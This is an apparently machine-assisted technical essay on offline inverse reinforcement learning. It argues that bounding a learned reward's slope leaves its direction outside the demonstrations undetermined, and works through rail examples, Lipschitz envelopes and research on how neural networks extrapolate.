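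Either bias can defeat relative pessimism. Suppose the demonstrated way of inserting the part needs 100 more steps, with D = 0.5 at each. Under log D, those steps earn about −69 without discounting. Knocking the part off the table ends the episode, and if D is 0.01 for that step, it earns −4.6. The off-support step has a much lower reward than any demonstrated step, but training pushes the agent toward it because the total return is higher. Under −log(1 − D), the agent may stall instead. Finishing in 10 steps at D = 0.5 earns 6.9, while holding an odd posture for 100 steps at D = 0.1 earns 10.5.

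*Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (2018) replaces the fixed zero with a learned reward for the state after the end, as if the agent stayed there forever. Adding a constant to all rewards, including that one, then adds the same amount to every discounted return, so the constant no longer affects the decision to stop. However, the method represents the state after every ending by the same vector. Finishing the task and dropping the part therefore earn the same reward afterwards, and their returns can differ only through the rewards earned before the end.

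### Multiplying the reward by κ

The method that Blondé and colleagues call pessimistic replaces r̂ with κr̂, where κ is above 0 and at most 1. With κ = 0.5, every slope halves and a reward of 4 falls to 2, but a reward of −2 rises to −1. They acknowledge that the method can raise negative rewards.

The scaling therefore moves r̂ towards pointwise pessimism only where r̂ is positive, and even there it may not lower r̂ enough. If r* is 1 and r̂ is 10, halving r̂ still leaves it 4 too high. Where r̂ is negative, scaling raises it and can remove pessimism. For example, a learned reward of −2 for a state worth −1.5 is pointwise pessimistic, but halving it gives −1, which is too high. Blondé and colleagues used −log(1 − D), which is positive, so the scaling lowered every reward in their experiments. It would have raised every reward if they had used log D, which is negative.

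Multiplying every return by the same constant κ also leaves the order of policies unchanged, so an overrated state at the top stays there. The smaller slope can still make the value function easier to learn, and the proof was meant to show this robustness.

Another version uses a κ that varies with the state and action. It shrinks the reward where a learned model of the environment is steep, meaning that a small change in the current state or action greatly changes the predicted next state. On the Hopper task, agents with this scaling got the same return as agents without it but kept to regions where the model was less steep. This version can change which policy is best, since it makes some regions less attractive than others. However, it responds to sensitive dynamics rather than missing data, and with negative rewards it would make the sensitive regions more attractive. The robustness theorem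 does not cover this version because it requires the same κ for every state and action.

### Subtracting a penalty for uncertainty

Subtraction lowers a reward whatever its sign. Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, use it in an algorithm for offline reinforcement learning called pessimistic value iteration. The algorithm works backwards from the last step and estimates the value of each action as

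estimated reward + estimated value of the next state − Γ(s, a).

The penalty Γ must, with high probability, be at least as large as the error in the first two terms. The estimate is then never too high and at most 2Γ too low. This deals with spurious correlation, where a rarely tried action looks best by luck. The remaining loss depends on how well the data cover the path of the optimal policy. Poor coverage of other paths does no harm, and there is a proof that no method can eliminate the uncertainty about the optimal path.

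Their dataset contains observed rewards between 0 and 1, so the level of the rewards is known. *Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2023) extends the algorithm to rewards learned from people's choices. The penalty must then also cover the error in the learned reward, which makes it harder to design. With n samples, the method's loss still shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, the usual rate when rewards are observed.

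Zhao and colleagues apply the penalty to offline IRL with an algorithm called Reward Learning with Pessimism. It takes recorded trajectories and labels showing what the expert would do in the recorded states. From these it estimates the transition probabilities and which actions the expert uses, puts both estimates into the formula with V and A, and subtracts a penalty b(s, a). The penalty shrinks as (s, a) appears more often in the data, and with high probability it exceeds the combined error from the two estimates.

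A state-action pair that never appears in the data shows why the penalty matters. Let V be 5 in the current state and 6 in the state the action leads to, and let A be 1. The true formula gives −1 + 5 − 6 = −2. The algorithm has no recorded transitions for this pair, so it estimates the next value as zero, and the unpenalised reward is −1 + 5 − 0 = 4, which is 6 too high. For unseen pairs, the penalty is a constant multiple of the episode length. If the penalty is 10, the reward becomes 4 − 10 = −6, which is below the true value of −2.

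The algorithm sets the level against which pessimism is measured by comparing two rewards built from the same V and A, one using the true transitions and expert policy and the other using estimates of them. The estimated reward is no higher than the true one at every state, action and time step, for every V and A considered. This pessimism is pointwise, but it is relative to the chosen V and A, and the demonstrations don't determine which choice matches the demonstrator's actual reward. If the chosen V and A make an unseen state attractive, the penalty accounts only for estimation error.

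The guarantee also assumes a finite set of states. The number of episodes it needs grows in proportion to the number of states, and the penalty depends on how often each state-action pair occurs in the data. With camera images, almost every pair would occur 0 or 1 times, so the penalty would be close to its maximum nearly everywhere, including on the demonstrations. A reward network needs another measure of uncertainty, such as distance from the data.

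### Pessimism about which rewards fit

Zhao and colleagues' formula requires the expert's policy to be optimal in every state, including states that the expert never reaches and the data may not cover. Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2024), in *Offline Inverse RL*, object that this is too strict and require only that the expert's policy has the highest return from the start of the task. Even with this weaker requirement, the feasible set (the rewards that meet it) is impossible to learn exactly from partial data, because nobody knows where the unrecorded actions lead.

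They instead bracket the true feasible set of rewards between two sets. The inner set contains the rewards that make the expert optimal under every transition model that fits the data, and the outer set contains those that do so under at least one. Their algorithm, PIRLO, also allows for sampling error. It keeps a reward in the inner set only if the data show with confidence that it belongs there, and removes a reward from the outer set only if the data show with confidence that it does not belong. With high probability, the true feasible set then contains the inner set and lies within the outer one. They call this property inclusion monotonicity, and use it to check candidate rewards against data from highway driving. This requires a larger dataset, and the required size includes a term that grows as the sixth power of the episode length.

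This pessimism concerns whether a reward explains the expert, and it does not limit how high the reward is. If a reward belongs to the inner set, so does the same reward plus 100, because episodes have a fixed length. Membership in the inner set therefore cannot guarantee pointwise pessimism.

The exact inner set guarantees part of relative pessimism when the data come only from an expert who always takes the same action in a given state and time step. Lazzati and colleagues prove that every reward in the set then scores the expert's action at least as high as any other action in the same demonstrated state. They regard this as a limitation because it brings IRL close to copying the expert. Once the data also include another action and show that it leads somewhere different, some rewards in the inner set can score that action above the expert's.

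The guarantee covers actions in demonstrated states, but an undemonstrated state can still score high. Suppose demonstrated steps earn 1, every undemonstrated action in a demonstrated state earns −20, and one unseen state earns 10 at the last step. The expert remains optimal wherever the undemonstrated actions lead, because reaching the unseen state requires an action whose −20 outweighs the 10. The reward therefore belongs to the inner set even though its highest score is outside the data. It would become dangerous in a new setting where the robot starts near the unseen state and can reach it without incurring the −20.

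### Pessimism in the policy search

*The Virtues of Pessimism in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) leaves the reward unchanged and makes the value function pessimistic. Its motivating example is a tree in which the expert always turns left. The learned reward correctly gives 1 to the leaf the expert reaches, but may also give 1 to another leaf by mistake. Ordinary reinforcement learning may have to search exponentially many leaves as the tree gets deeper. Even if the reward is low everywhere off the expert's path, the learner has to try the other branches to find that out. The paper calls a pessimistic reward "pessimism in the wrong space" because it does not spare the learner this search, whereas a value function that is already low for turning right does.

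The formal definition they adopt also avoids the problem of the level. It chooses a value function Q that makes the average of

Q(s, π(s)) − Q(s, a)

as low as possible over recorded states s and actions a, while penalising any Q that is inconsistent with the rewards and transitions in the data. The policy π then maximises the same difference. Adding a constant to Q changes neither term of the comparison relative to the other, so the reference point is the recorded behaviour and not an unknown true reward.

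They tested four offline algorithms as the policy-training step of IRL on four simulated robots. In 14 of the 16 combinations, the offline algorithm needed fewer rounds on average to hold 90% of expert performance than a standard algorithm that also had the expert's data. Both exceptions were on HalfCheetah. In a maze that requires long exploration, one of the pessimistic algorithms reached 97% of expert performance, compared with 74% for copying the expert's actions and 21% for the standard algorithm.

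These results measure how fast a policy learns while it still has access to the environment. As in GAIL, new trajectories from each round corrected the reward, which could not happen in a fully offline system. Wu and colleagues also caution that staying close to the expert may be wrong if the robot cannot reproduce the expert's policy and has to reach the same goal another way.

Where a designer puts the pessimism also affects what happens when someone reuses the reward. In the tree, a pessimistic value function keeps its own policy on the left branch, but r̂ still gives 1 to the wrong leaf. If another team trains a policy on r̂ with an ordinary algorithm, that policy can end up at the wrong leaf.

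## Why a slope bound leaves the direction open

Unlike a pessimistic value function, a slope bound acts on r̂ itself, so anyone who reuses the reward inherits the bound. But it does not make the reward pessimistic, for these reasons:

1. The bound limits how steep r̂ is, and a rise satisfies it as well as an equally steep fall.
2. The demonstrations constrain r̂ only at the inputs they contain.
3. Outside the data, r̂ can therefore rise or fall while still fitting the demonstrations and obeying the bound.
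4. Training a policy on r̂ favours the places where it rises.

### The bound has no sign

The Lipschitz condition limits |r̂(x) − r̂(x′)|, and the absolute value discards the sign of the difference. If r̂ meets the condition, so does −r̂, which ranks every pair of inputs in the opposite order. A gradient penalty also ignores sign because it depends only on the gradient's length. A reward that rises by 3 per unit of distance from the demonstrations therefore gets the same penalty as one that falls by 3.

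Fixing the sign of the slope requires an extra term. *Expressive Monotonic Neural Networks* (Nolte, Kitouni and Williams, 2023) describes a network whose output never falls as a chosen input grows. The construction starts with a network whose derivative with respect to each input lies between −λ and λ, then adds λ times the chosen input. The derivative of the sum with respect to that input lies between 0 and 2λ, so the output cannot fall as the input grows, whether or not there are training data nearby. In a one-dimensional test, this network never decreased where training data were missing, while unconstrained networks behaved unpredictably there.

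The designer has to choose the direction of the added term. Nolte and colleagues developed their network for the LHCb experiment at CERN, where software decides in real time which particle collisions to keep. Physicists are looking for unusual collisions, so the network's scores rise as certain measurements become more extreme. A designer who wants a cautious robot would choose the opposite direction, and the slope-bounded part of the network works equally well with either.

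### Where the data stop

The demonstrations alone do not supply the direction either. *Extrapolation-Aware Nonparametric Statistical Inference* (2024) explains that the distribution that generates the data does not specify a function outside its support, so any conclusion there needs an extrapolation assumption. The paper assumes that the function's derivatives are no more extreme outside the support than on it. This gives an upper and a lower bound, which coincide on the support and can separate outside it.

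Recording more of the same behaviour does not remove the need for an assumption because, as Lazzati and colleagues point out, even infinitely many episodes would stay inside the support.

The rest of the argument assumes that the demonstrations fix the reward at every recorded input. In fact, even unlimited demonstrations leave the reward ambiguous, as Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli note in *Reward Compatibility* (2025). The assumption therefore favors the slope bound, since uncertainty about the recorded rewards would only widen the ranges below.

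### The highest and lowest smooth rewards

For example, a robot might move along a straight rail, with its position as the state. The demonstrations cover positions 0, 1 and 2, where the rewards are 0, 0.5 and 1. What values can r̂ take at position 5?

With L = 1, the reward can change by at most 1 per unit of distance. Position 2 is 3 units away and has reward 1, so the reward at 5 must lie between −2 and 4. Position 1 gives a range of −3.5 to 4.5, and position 0 gives −5 to 5. All three limits must hold, which leaves −2 to 4. With L = 0.5, the same calculation gives −0.5 to 2.5.

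In general, let the demonstrated inputs be x₁, x₂, … with rewards r₁, r₂, …, and suppose these rewards are themselves compatible with the bound, so |r_i − r_j| ≤ L · d(x_i, x_j). The upper and lower envelopes are

upper(x) = min over i of ( r_i + L · d(x, x_i) )

lower(x) = max over i of ( r_i − L · d(x, x_i) ).

This construction goes back to McShane and Whitney in the 1930s. According to *Lipschitz Extensions and Approximations* (Gutev, 2020), they used the lower formula, and Czipszer and Gehér later used the upper one. Gutev notes in *On real-valued functions of Lipschitz type* (2024) that using both together shortens the proof.

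*Every reward that fits the data and obeys the bound lies between the lower and upper envelopes.* If g is such a reward, then g(x) ≤ r_i + L · d(x, x_i) for every i, so g(x) is at most the smallest of these numbers, which is upper(x). Similarly, g(x) is at least lower(x).

*The envelopes fit the data.* At a demonstrated input x_j, the i = j term in the upper formula is r_j. Compatibility gives r_i + L · d(x_j, x_i) ≥ r_j for every i, so no term is smaller and the minimum is r_j. The lower formula gives r_j for the same reason.

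*The envelopes obey the slope bound.* Take any two inputs x and y, and let x_i be the demonstration that gives the minimum at y. The distance from x to x_i is at most the distance from x to y plus the distance from y to x_i. So

upper(x) ≤ r_i + L · d(x, x_i) ≤ r_i + L · d(y, x_i) + L · d(x, y) = upper(y) + L · d(x, y).

Swapping x and y gives the other half of the condition. Reversing the signs gives the proof for the lower envelope.

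*Every value between the envelopes is attainable.* For any t between 0 and 1, define g = t · upper + (1 − t) · lower. This mixture fits the data because both envelopes do, and its slope is at most tL + (1 − t)L = L. As t goes from 0 to 1, g(x) passes through every value from lower(x) to upper(x).

On the rail, the allowed ranges beyond the last demonstration are:

| Position | Range with L = 0.5 | Range with L = 1 |
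|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.5 to 1.5 | 0 to 2 |
| 4 | 0 to 2 | −1 to 3 |
| 5 | −0.5 to 2.5 | −2 to 4 |

With L = 0.5, the bound fully determines the reward between the demonstrations. At position 1.5, for example, both envelopes equal 0.75. At position 5, however, the same bound allows a range of rewards 3 units wide. The average of the two envelopes is 1 everywhere beyond position 2, so the reward could also stay flat there.

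A reward can satisfy the slope bound and still be fairly cautious. Gutev's 2024 paper proves that if the demonstrated rewards lie between a and b, some reward with the same slope bound fits them and stays strictly between a and b at every other input. The proof cuts off the envelopes at a and b and averages them. On the rail, with a = 0 and b = 1, this gives 0.5 at position 5 and scores every undemonstrated position below the best demonstrated one. But a reward that climbs to 2.5 also satisfies the slope bound, so the bound alone doesn't select the cautious one.

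Khan, Saveski and Ugander (2023), in *Off-policy evaluation beyond overlap*, use the same kind of range to evaluate a new policy from records of an old one. Where the old policy never took some action, they assume that the average outcome is Lipschitz and report an interval instead of a single estimate. They can then vary L to see how much their conclusions depend on it. Their assumption concerns the true outcome, whereas a slope bound on r̂ constrains only the network. If r* also has a finite slope L*, and r̂ is correct on the demonstrations, then

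|r̂(x) − r*(x)| ≤ (L̂ + L*) · distance from x to the nearest demonstration.

If both slopes are 0.5, r̂ can be wrong by up to 3 at position 5, in either direction.

### What a policy gains by leaving

Let the robot start at position 2 and move at most one unit per step, with L = 0.5 and a discount factor of 0.9. If it stays at 2, it earns 1 at every step, which is worth 10 in total. If it walks to 5 and stays there, its return is

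upper envelope: 1 + 0.9 · 1.5 + 0.81 · 2 + 7.29 · 2.5 = 22.195

lower envelope: 1 + 0.9 · 0.5 + 0.81 · 0 + 7.29 · (−0.5) = −2.195.

The factor 7.29 is the total discounted weight of all steps from the third onwards. Both rewards fit the demonstrations perfectly and have the same Lipschitz constant, but a robot trained on the upper envelope goes to position 5, while one trained on the lower envelope stays at 2.

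If the learned reward changes at a steady rate s beyond position 2, walking to 5 has a predicted return of 10 + 24.39s, while staying has a predicted return of 10. The robot therefore leaves the demonstrated region whenever s is positive, however small. Even with s = 0.01, walking to 5 has a predicted return of 10.24. If the true reward follows the lower envelope, the robot gets −2.195 instead of 10, a loss of 12.195 whether s was 0.01 or 0.5.

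The opposite mistake leads to an equal loss in this example. If the true reward follows the upper envelope and r̂ follows the lower one, the robot stays at position 2 and forgoes 12.195. So the slope bound alone gives no reason to prefer caution. The reason for caution is that the optimiser can choose among many ways of leaving the data and, as Buckman and colleagues argue, bad policies far outnumber good ones.

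For example, suppose ten such rails lead away from position 2, and along each one r̂ is equally likely to follow the upper or the lower envelope, independently of the others. The chance that r̂ rises along at least one rail is 1 − 1/1,024, or about 99.9%. In that case, the trained robot follows a rising rail, with a predicted return of 22.195. If the true reward rises along only one rail in ten, regardless of what r̂ does there, the robot's average true return is about 0.24, compared with 10 for staying put.

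*Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2025) studies the same optimizer's curse in choosing treatments for individuals. The paper notes that correcting the inflated estimate afterwards does not produce a better policy. Its method tests the chosen policy on held-out data and requires that the policy that collected the data had some chance of choosing each treatment. Offline demonstrations often fail this requirement. On the rail, both envelopes would score perfectly on held-out demonstrations from positions 0 to 2.

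Training may not find the high reward at position 5. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) analyses policy gradient methods, which adjust a policy step by step towards higher reward. It shows that a wrong reward for some output has little effect if the initial policy rarely produces that output. These results cover a single decision and a simple class of policies, and the largest initial probability the proof allows shrinks exponentially with the length of training. Still, they suggest that a policy could miss an isolated peak in r̂ far from the demonstrations.

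But a slope bound makes high peaks less isolated. With L = 0.5, a reward of 2.5 at position 5 forces the reward to be exactly 2 at position 4 and 1.5 at position 3, so every step the robot takes from the demonstrations toward position 5 earns more than staying put. The highest peaks the bound permits slope all the way back to a demonstration, which makes them easier for gradual training to find than a narrow spike. A lower peak's slopes can end before they reach the data.

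### What the bound rules out

A slope bound does exclude some dangerous rewards. Let r_max be the best demonstrated reward. An input x can score higher only if upper(x) is above r_max, which means that

L · d(x, x_i) > r_max − r_i for every demonstration i.

No input within a distance of (r_max − r_i)/L from demonstration i can have a reward above r_max, the best demonstrated reward. On the rail with L = 0.5, this distance is 2 around position 0, 1 around position 1, and 0 around position 2. The reward therefore can't exceed r_max anywhere from −2 to 2, but it can be higher to the right of 2, reaching up to 1.005 at position 2.01. With L = 1, the distances halve, and even position 1.75, which lies between two demonstrations, can have a reward of up to 1.25.

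This protection comes entirely from demonstrations with low rewards. If a dataset contains only expert behaviour, and r̂ scores all of it close to r_max, the excluded distances are close to zero, so nearly every input outside the data could score higher than the demonstrations. A dataset that also contains failures gives more protection, but only near the failures and only if the learned reward scores them low.

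*Global optimization of Lipschitz functions* (Malherbe and Vayatis, 2017) uses almost the same condition to search for the maximum of an unknown function. Its algorithm, LIPO, draws points at random and evaluates the function only where the upper envelope is at least as high as the best value found so far. This deliberate optimism works because each evaluation reveals the true value, and a disappointing value lowers the envelope around that point, but offline IRL has no such evaluation.

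The bound also limits the width of the range. At x, both envelopes differ from the nearest demonstration's reward by at most Ld, where d is the distance to that demonstration, so the range is at most 2Ld wide. At position 5, with L = 0.5 and d = 3, this limit is 2 · 0.5 · 3 = 3, which is the exact width.

If the space is bounded, the reward is also capped everywhere in it. Adamczyk, Tiomkin and Kulkarni (2023) show in *Leveraging Prior Knowledge in Reinforcement Learning via Double-Sided Bounds* that no reward can exceed the lowest sampled reward plus L times the largest distance between two points in the space. For a rail from 0 to 5, the cap is 0 + 0.5 · 5 = 2.5. Their corresponding floor is 1 − 0.5 · 5 = −1.5, which is looser than the lower envelope. Such a cap can stop estimates from growing without limit, but here it is still two and a half times the best demonstrated reward.

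### Denser data

The range of rewards the bound allows is narrower closer to a demonstration, so more data solves the problem in the regions it covers. If demonstrated positions lie 0.1 apart and L is 0.5, every position between two neighbours is within 0.05 of one of them, and the range is at most 0.05 wide. With coverage like this over the whole space, the direction of the reward outside the data would hardly matter.

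But demonstrations that all do a task the same way cluster together. Adding a thousand more between positions 0 and 2 would leave the range of possible rewards at position 5 at −0.5 to 2.5, because the nearest demonstration would still be at position 2.

Covering a whole space is also expensive. Tang, Feng and colleagues (2020), in *Off-Policy Interval Estimation with Lipschitz Value Iteration*, compute envelopes for value functions instead of rewards. If the value function has a slope of at most η, the gap between their upper and lower estimates of a policy's return is at most

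2η / (1 − γ) · covering radius,

where the covering radius is the distance from the worst-covered point to its nearest data point. This radius typically shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/k) for n data points in k dimensions, provided that the data cover the places where the policy goes. Halving it therefore takes 2^k times as many points, or about a thousand times as many in ten dimensions and a million times as many in twenty. Malherbe and Vayatis prove that no search algorithm can beat this rate in the worst case, even if it knows the slope bound and can choose where to evaluate the function. The hard cases in the proof are functions that are almost flat except for a spike.

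Adding inputs without rewards doesn't narrow the range either. Khan and colleagues show that points with unknown outcomes never tighten each other's limits. For example, the reward at position 4 is at most 2, so the reward at position 5 is at most 2.5, but position 2 already implied that limit. Applying a gradient penalty at many inputs outside the data makes the slope bound more reliable there but doesn't change the allowed range.

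### Tighter bounds

Reducing L limits pessimism as much as optimism, because it raises the lowest reward that r̂ can reach by as much as it lowers the highest. When L falls from 1 to 0.5, the maximum at position 5 drops from 4 to 2.5 and the minimum rises from −2 to −0.5.

The slope bound matters when a cautious r̂ would have to drop steeply. Suppose position 3 is past the end of the rail and the robot falls off there, with a true reward of −10. If L is 0.5, any r̂ that fits the demonstrations must assign position 3 a reward of at least 0.5, which is 10.5 too high. To reach −10, r̂ would need a slope of 11.

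Even the lower envelope can then lead to a bad decision. For example, the robot might face a single choice between two moves. A careful move certainly earns 0.5. A fast move ends at position 2 with probability 0.8 and at position 3 with probability 0.2. Under the lower envelope, the fast move is worth 0.8 · 1 + 0.2 · 0.5 = 0.9, so the robot prefers it, even though its true value is 0.8 · 1 + 0.2 · (−10) = −1.2.

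A slope bound can also make relative pessimism impossible. On the rail, relative pessimism requires every undemonstrated position to score below 0, the lowest demonstrated reward. But with L = 0.5, the reward to the right of position 2 can fall below 0 only beyond position 4. The bound forces undemonstrated states near a highly rewarded demonstration to have high rewards too.

Sharp drops are common in practice. *Coarse-Grained Smoothness for RL in Metric Spaces* (Gottesman, Asadi and colleagues, 2021) points out that many navigation and robotics tasks give a reward for reaching a set of goal states, so the reward jumps at the edge of that set. No finite L bounds the slope of such a reward. The paper suggests measuring the slope only between points at least a distance α apart, which gives a finite constant for any bounded function.

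In one experiment, a simulated swimmer in a river gets a small reward downstream and a larger one upstream. The value function has jumps, so its Lipschitz constant is infinite. An existing exploration algorithm, run with different values of L, earned the most reward with L near 1, which matched the steepest slope at a coarse scale. Larger values made it explore too much. But the swimmer could test an optimistic estimate by swimming to the place it described. A coarse Lipschitz bound can handle jumps, but it limits the function equally from above and below, so it doesn't determine whether estimates outside the data should be optimistic or pessimistic.

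L cannot fall below 0.5 without misfitting the data, because positions 0 and 2 are 2 units apart and their rewards differ by 1. If the designer sets L to 0.1 anyway, the least-squares fit gives the three demonstrated positions rewards of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6. The reward can still rise by 0.1 per unit beyond position 2. Walking to position 5 is then worth 8.44 and staying is worth 6, so training still sends the robot away from the data.

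When all demonstrated rewards are equal, L can be lowered to zero. For instance, if a method gives every expert step a reward of 1, a reward of 1 everywhere fits the data perfectly. Staying at position 2 and walking to position 5 are then both worth 10, so the reward doesn't favor staying, or returning if the policy drifts away. Caution would require a negative s, but lowering L only moves s closer to zero, whether s is positive or negative. A trained network is rarely exactly flat, and any small remaining slope can make either option score higher.

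## Which extrapolation training tends to pick

The envelopes show what a slope bound permits, but training produces only one of the functions between them. It may usually produce one that levels off or decreases away from the data. If so, a slope bound would be enough in practice, even though it also permits rewards that climb.

Evidence from image models partly supports this objection. But networks with a few numerical inputs usually continue the trend they learned at the edge of the data, so a reward that rises towards the goal keeps rising past it.

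### A critic trained on two groups

In the rail example, suppose the expert data is at position 2 and the other data is at position 0. A critic f, the scoring network of a Wasserstein GAN, learns to maximise f(2) − f(0) with a slope of at most 1. The positions are 2 units apart, so the difference cannot exceed 2. To reach 2, f has to rise at slope 1 everywhere between them, because any shallower stretch would require a slope above 1 elsewhere. Adding a constant to f doesn't change the difference, so we can set f(0) = 0, which gives f(2) = 2.

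The objective has no term for positions beyond 2, so all three critics are optimal. The last two columns give the gradient penalty at a point beyond 2, with a target slope of 1 and a weight of 10.

| Critic beyond position 2 | f(5) | Two-sided penalty | One-sided penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| keeps rising, f(s) = s | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| stays flat, f(s) = 2 | 2 | 10 | 0 |
| turns down, f(s) = 4 − s | −1 | 0 | 0 |

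The linear critic scores position 5 above the expert. With a discount factor of 0.9, the discounted return under this critic is 20 for staying at position 2 and 44.39 for walking from there to position 5 and staying.

The one-sided penalty is zero for all three critics. The two-sided penalty rules out the flat critic, because it penalizes slopes shallower than the target as well as steeper ones, but it is the same for the rising and falling critics. In the usual implementation, neither penalty applies beyond position 2, because the sampled points lie on lines between the two groups.

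Between the groups, the choice of penalty matters less. Petzka, Fischer and Lukovnikov (2017), in *On the regularization of Wasserstein GANs*, show that maximising the objective pushes the slope up to the permitted limit anyway. They prefer the one-sided version because the optimal critic has slope 1 only between points paired by the plan that moves one group onto the other over the least total distance. Elsewhere its slope can be lower, and a two-sided penalty makes it too steep. *Improved Training of Wasserstein GANs* (2017), which proposed the penalty, compared both versions on 174 network architectures. The two-sided version produced slightly better images, but the difference was not statistically significant.

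In another example from Petzka and colleagues, the real data are at 0, the generated data are at −1 and 1, and the optimal critic is 1 − |x|. This critic falls on both sides of the real data because there are low-scored data on both sides. On the rail, other data at position 4, with the same weight as those at 0, would bring f(4) down to 0 and keep f(5) between −1 and 1.

### The length of the gradient at the optimum

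A similar result holds for a loss designed for classification. Serrurier, Mamalet and colleagues (2020), in *Achieving robustness in classification using optimal transport with hinge regularization*, label one class y = 1 and the other y = −1. With the expert's data as the first class, they minimise

average of f on other data − average of f on expert data + λ · average of max(0, 1 − y·f(x))

over all functions with a slope of at most 1. The last term penalises inputs that f puts on the wrong side of zero or too close to it. They prove that at least one minimiser has a gradient of length 1 almost everywhere, provided that the transport plan belonging to the problem has a density. Béthune, Novello and colleagues (2023), in *Robust One-Class Classification with Signed Distance Function using 1-Lipschitz Neural Networks*, apply the result to a bounded region that they fill with artificial negative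 examples.

The theorem fixes the gradient's length but not its direction. On the rail, f(s) = s − 1 minimises the loss, since it gives the expert 1 and the other data −1. A function that follows the same line up to position 2 and then turns down also minimises it. Both functions have a slope of size 1 everywhere, except at the second function's kink.

A two-sided penalty, which pushes the gradient's length toward 1, also discourages r̂ from peaking at the demonstrations, the shape that would keep a policy there. If r̂ has a gradient of length 1 at a demonstrated state, a small step along it reaches a state with a higher reward. The demonstrated state can be a local maximum only if r̂ instead has a kink there, like the tip of 1 − |x|. A smooth network has to round off the tip, where its slope passes through zero, and Petzka and colleagues point out that a two-sided penalty works against this.

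### Straight lines beyond the data

Many networks use the ReLU activation, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. The output of such a network is linear within each of a finite number of input regions. A straight path away from the data eventually enters a region it never leaves, and from there the output rises or falls at a constant rate or stays flat.

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) showed in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* that a trained network becomes nearly linear along a path almost as soon as the path leaves the data. They proved this for very wide two-layer networks trained by gradient descent on squared error. Along any ray from the origin, the slope comes within ε of a constant at a distance proportional to 1/ε. The constant depends on the training data and the direction of the ray.

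They then trained ordinary networks with two or four layers on simple curved functions such as quadratics and cosines. In more than 2,000 combinations of dataset and training settings, they followed 5,000 random directions out of the training region and fitted a straight line to 100 predictions along each. The line explained more than 99% of the variation in over 96% of cases.

On the rail with rewards 0, 0.5 and 1, a straight continuation gives 2.5 at position 5. It follows the upper envelope for L = 0.5, so it is the highest continuation the bound allows.

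Linear extrapolation works well if the true function is linear and the training data cover every direction from the origin. Xu and colleagues found much larger errors when they held one input constant during training or restricted some inputs to one sign. Expert demonstrations often have such gaps. For example, if the expert always holds the part level, the demonstrations do not determine how r̂ changes with tilt.

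In classifiers, the same behaviour appears as overconfidence. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that, under a mild condition on the weights, multiplying almost any input by a large enough number drives a ReLU classifier's confidence in some class towards 100%. To measure how large the number must be, they scaled up images of random noise until the confidence reached 99.9%. The median factor was 1.5 for a classifier of handwritten digits, 28.1 for house numbers, and 8.1 and 9.9 for two sets of small photographs.

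Far from the data, the probability D that a ReLU discriminator assigns to the behaviour being the expert's would therefore approach 1 or 0. The theorem does not determine which. If the logit rises along the ray, the reward −log(1 − D) grows without limit.

*Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation* (Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne, 2025) confirms this pattern in standard ReLU networks trained on a sine wave, a line and a parabola, with five random seeds each. Outside the data, the networks typically continued the local trend from the edge. *A Special Case of Quadratic Extrapolation Under the Neural Tangent Kernel* (Kim, 2025) refines the pattern for points near the origin, where the results about distant points do not apply. The theory of very wide networks gives a quadratic continuation there.

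The results for ReLU do not automatically carry over to smooth activations such as GELU. Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026), in *Exactness at Inference*, measured a GELU network and found that its predictions diverged from the target on both sides. One might expect such a network to level off on one side, because a single GELU unit grows on one side and fades to zero on the other.

### Plateaus

Other network designs level off outside the data. In *Why Can't Neural Networks Master Extrapolation?*, Dakhmouche and Gorji (2025) study networks with one input and tanh or sigmoid activations, which flatten out for large inputs. They prove that the output converges exponentially fast to a constant on each side of the training interval. These constants depend on the trained weights, and the result does not guarantee that they are low.

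For example, the reward 0.5 + 0.657 · tanh(s − 1) fits the three demonstrated rewards on the rail to within rounding, has a slope of at most 0.66, and levels off at about 1.16. Under this reward, walking to position 5 is worth 11.38 and staying at position 2 is worth 10, so the robot still leaves. Any reward that is rising at the last demonstration and then gradually flattens levels off above that demonstration's score.

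Layer normalisation, which rescales a layer's activations to a standard mean and spread, also prevents unlimited growth. Ziomek and colleagues prove that one such layer anywhere in a very wide network keeps the network's expected output bounded at every input, and in their experiments the outputs quickly levelled off. But the bound limits the output's size in both directions and grows in proportion to the number of training points, so with thousands of demonstrations it could permit rewards far above any in the data. They also show that the guarantee depends on how training finds the weights, because some networks with layer normalisation fit the data perfectly and still have unbounded outputs.

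The designer can limit r̂ directly by clipping it at the best demonstrated reward, but any unfamiliar state can still reach that maximum. Suppose the demonstrated steps average 0.6 and only a brief moment of each episode reaches 1. A policy that finds an unfamiliar state with a clipped reward of 1 and stays there gets more reward than the expert. Clipping below all the demonstrated rewards would give every demonstrated step the same reward, unless the designer could tell which inputs were unfamiliar and clipped only those.

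Weight decay tends to make r̂ less steep, but it does not make a rising r̂ fall. The classifiers in Hein and colleagues' scaling test all used weight decay and still reached 99.9% confidence. The same paper proves that a network built from bumps centred on the training points gives every class nearly equal probability far from the data. For a two-class discriminator, that means D is close to 0.5, which is below the score of well-recognised expert behaviour but above the score of recorded failures. A policy would therefore earn more reward in an unknown state than in a known bad one.

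The gradient penalty of Blondé and colleagues is meant to flatten the reward around the expert's data, but a flat reward there is also a problem, because a near miss, such as the part resting just beside the hole, then scores almost as high as success.

### Unfamiliar images

The best evidence for the objection comes from Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*. They trained image and text models on eight datasets, with three kinds of loss, and tested them on increasingly unfamiliar inputs. Predictions tended to move towards a constant close to the best guess a model could make without seeing the input.

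Their explanation is that training tunes each layer's weights to the patterns in familiar inputs. Unfamiliar inputs match those patterns less well, so their signal shrinks as it passes through the layers. The output then comes mostly from the network's constant terms, which add up to something close to the best guess possible without seeing the input.

This does not contradict the straight lines that Xu and colleagues found. They tested networks with few inputs, far beyond the training range, whereas pixel values stay within fixed limits and an image is usually unfamiliar because of its content. Their setup resembles a robot that works from joint positions and velocities more than one that works from a camera.

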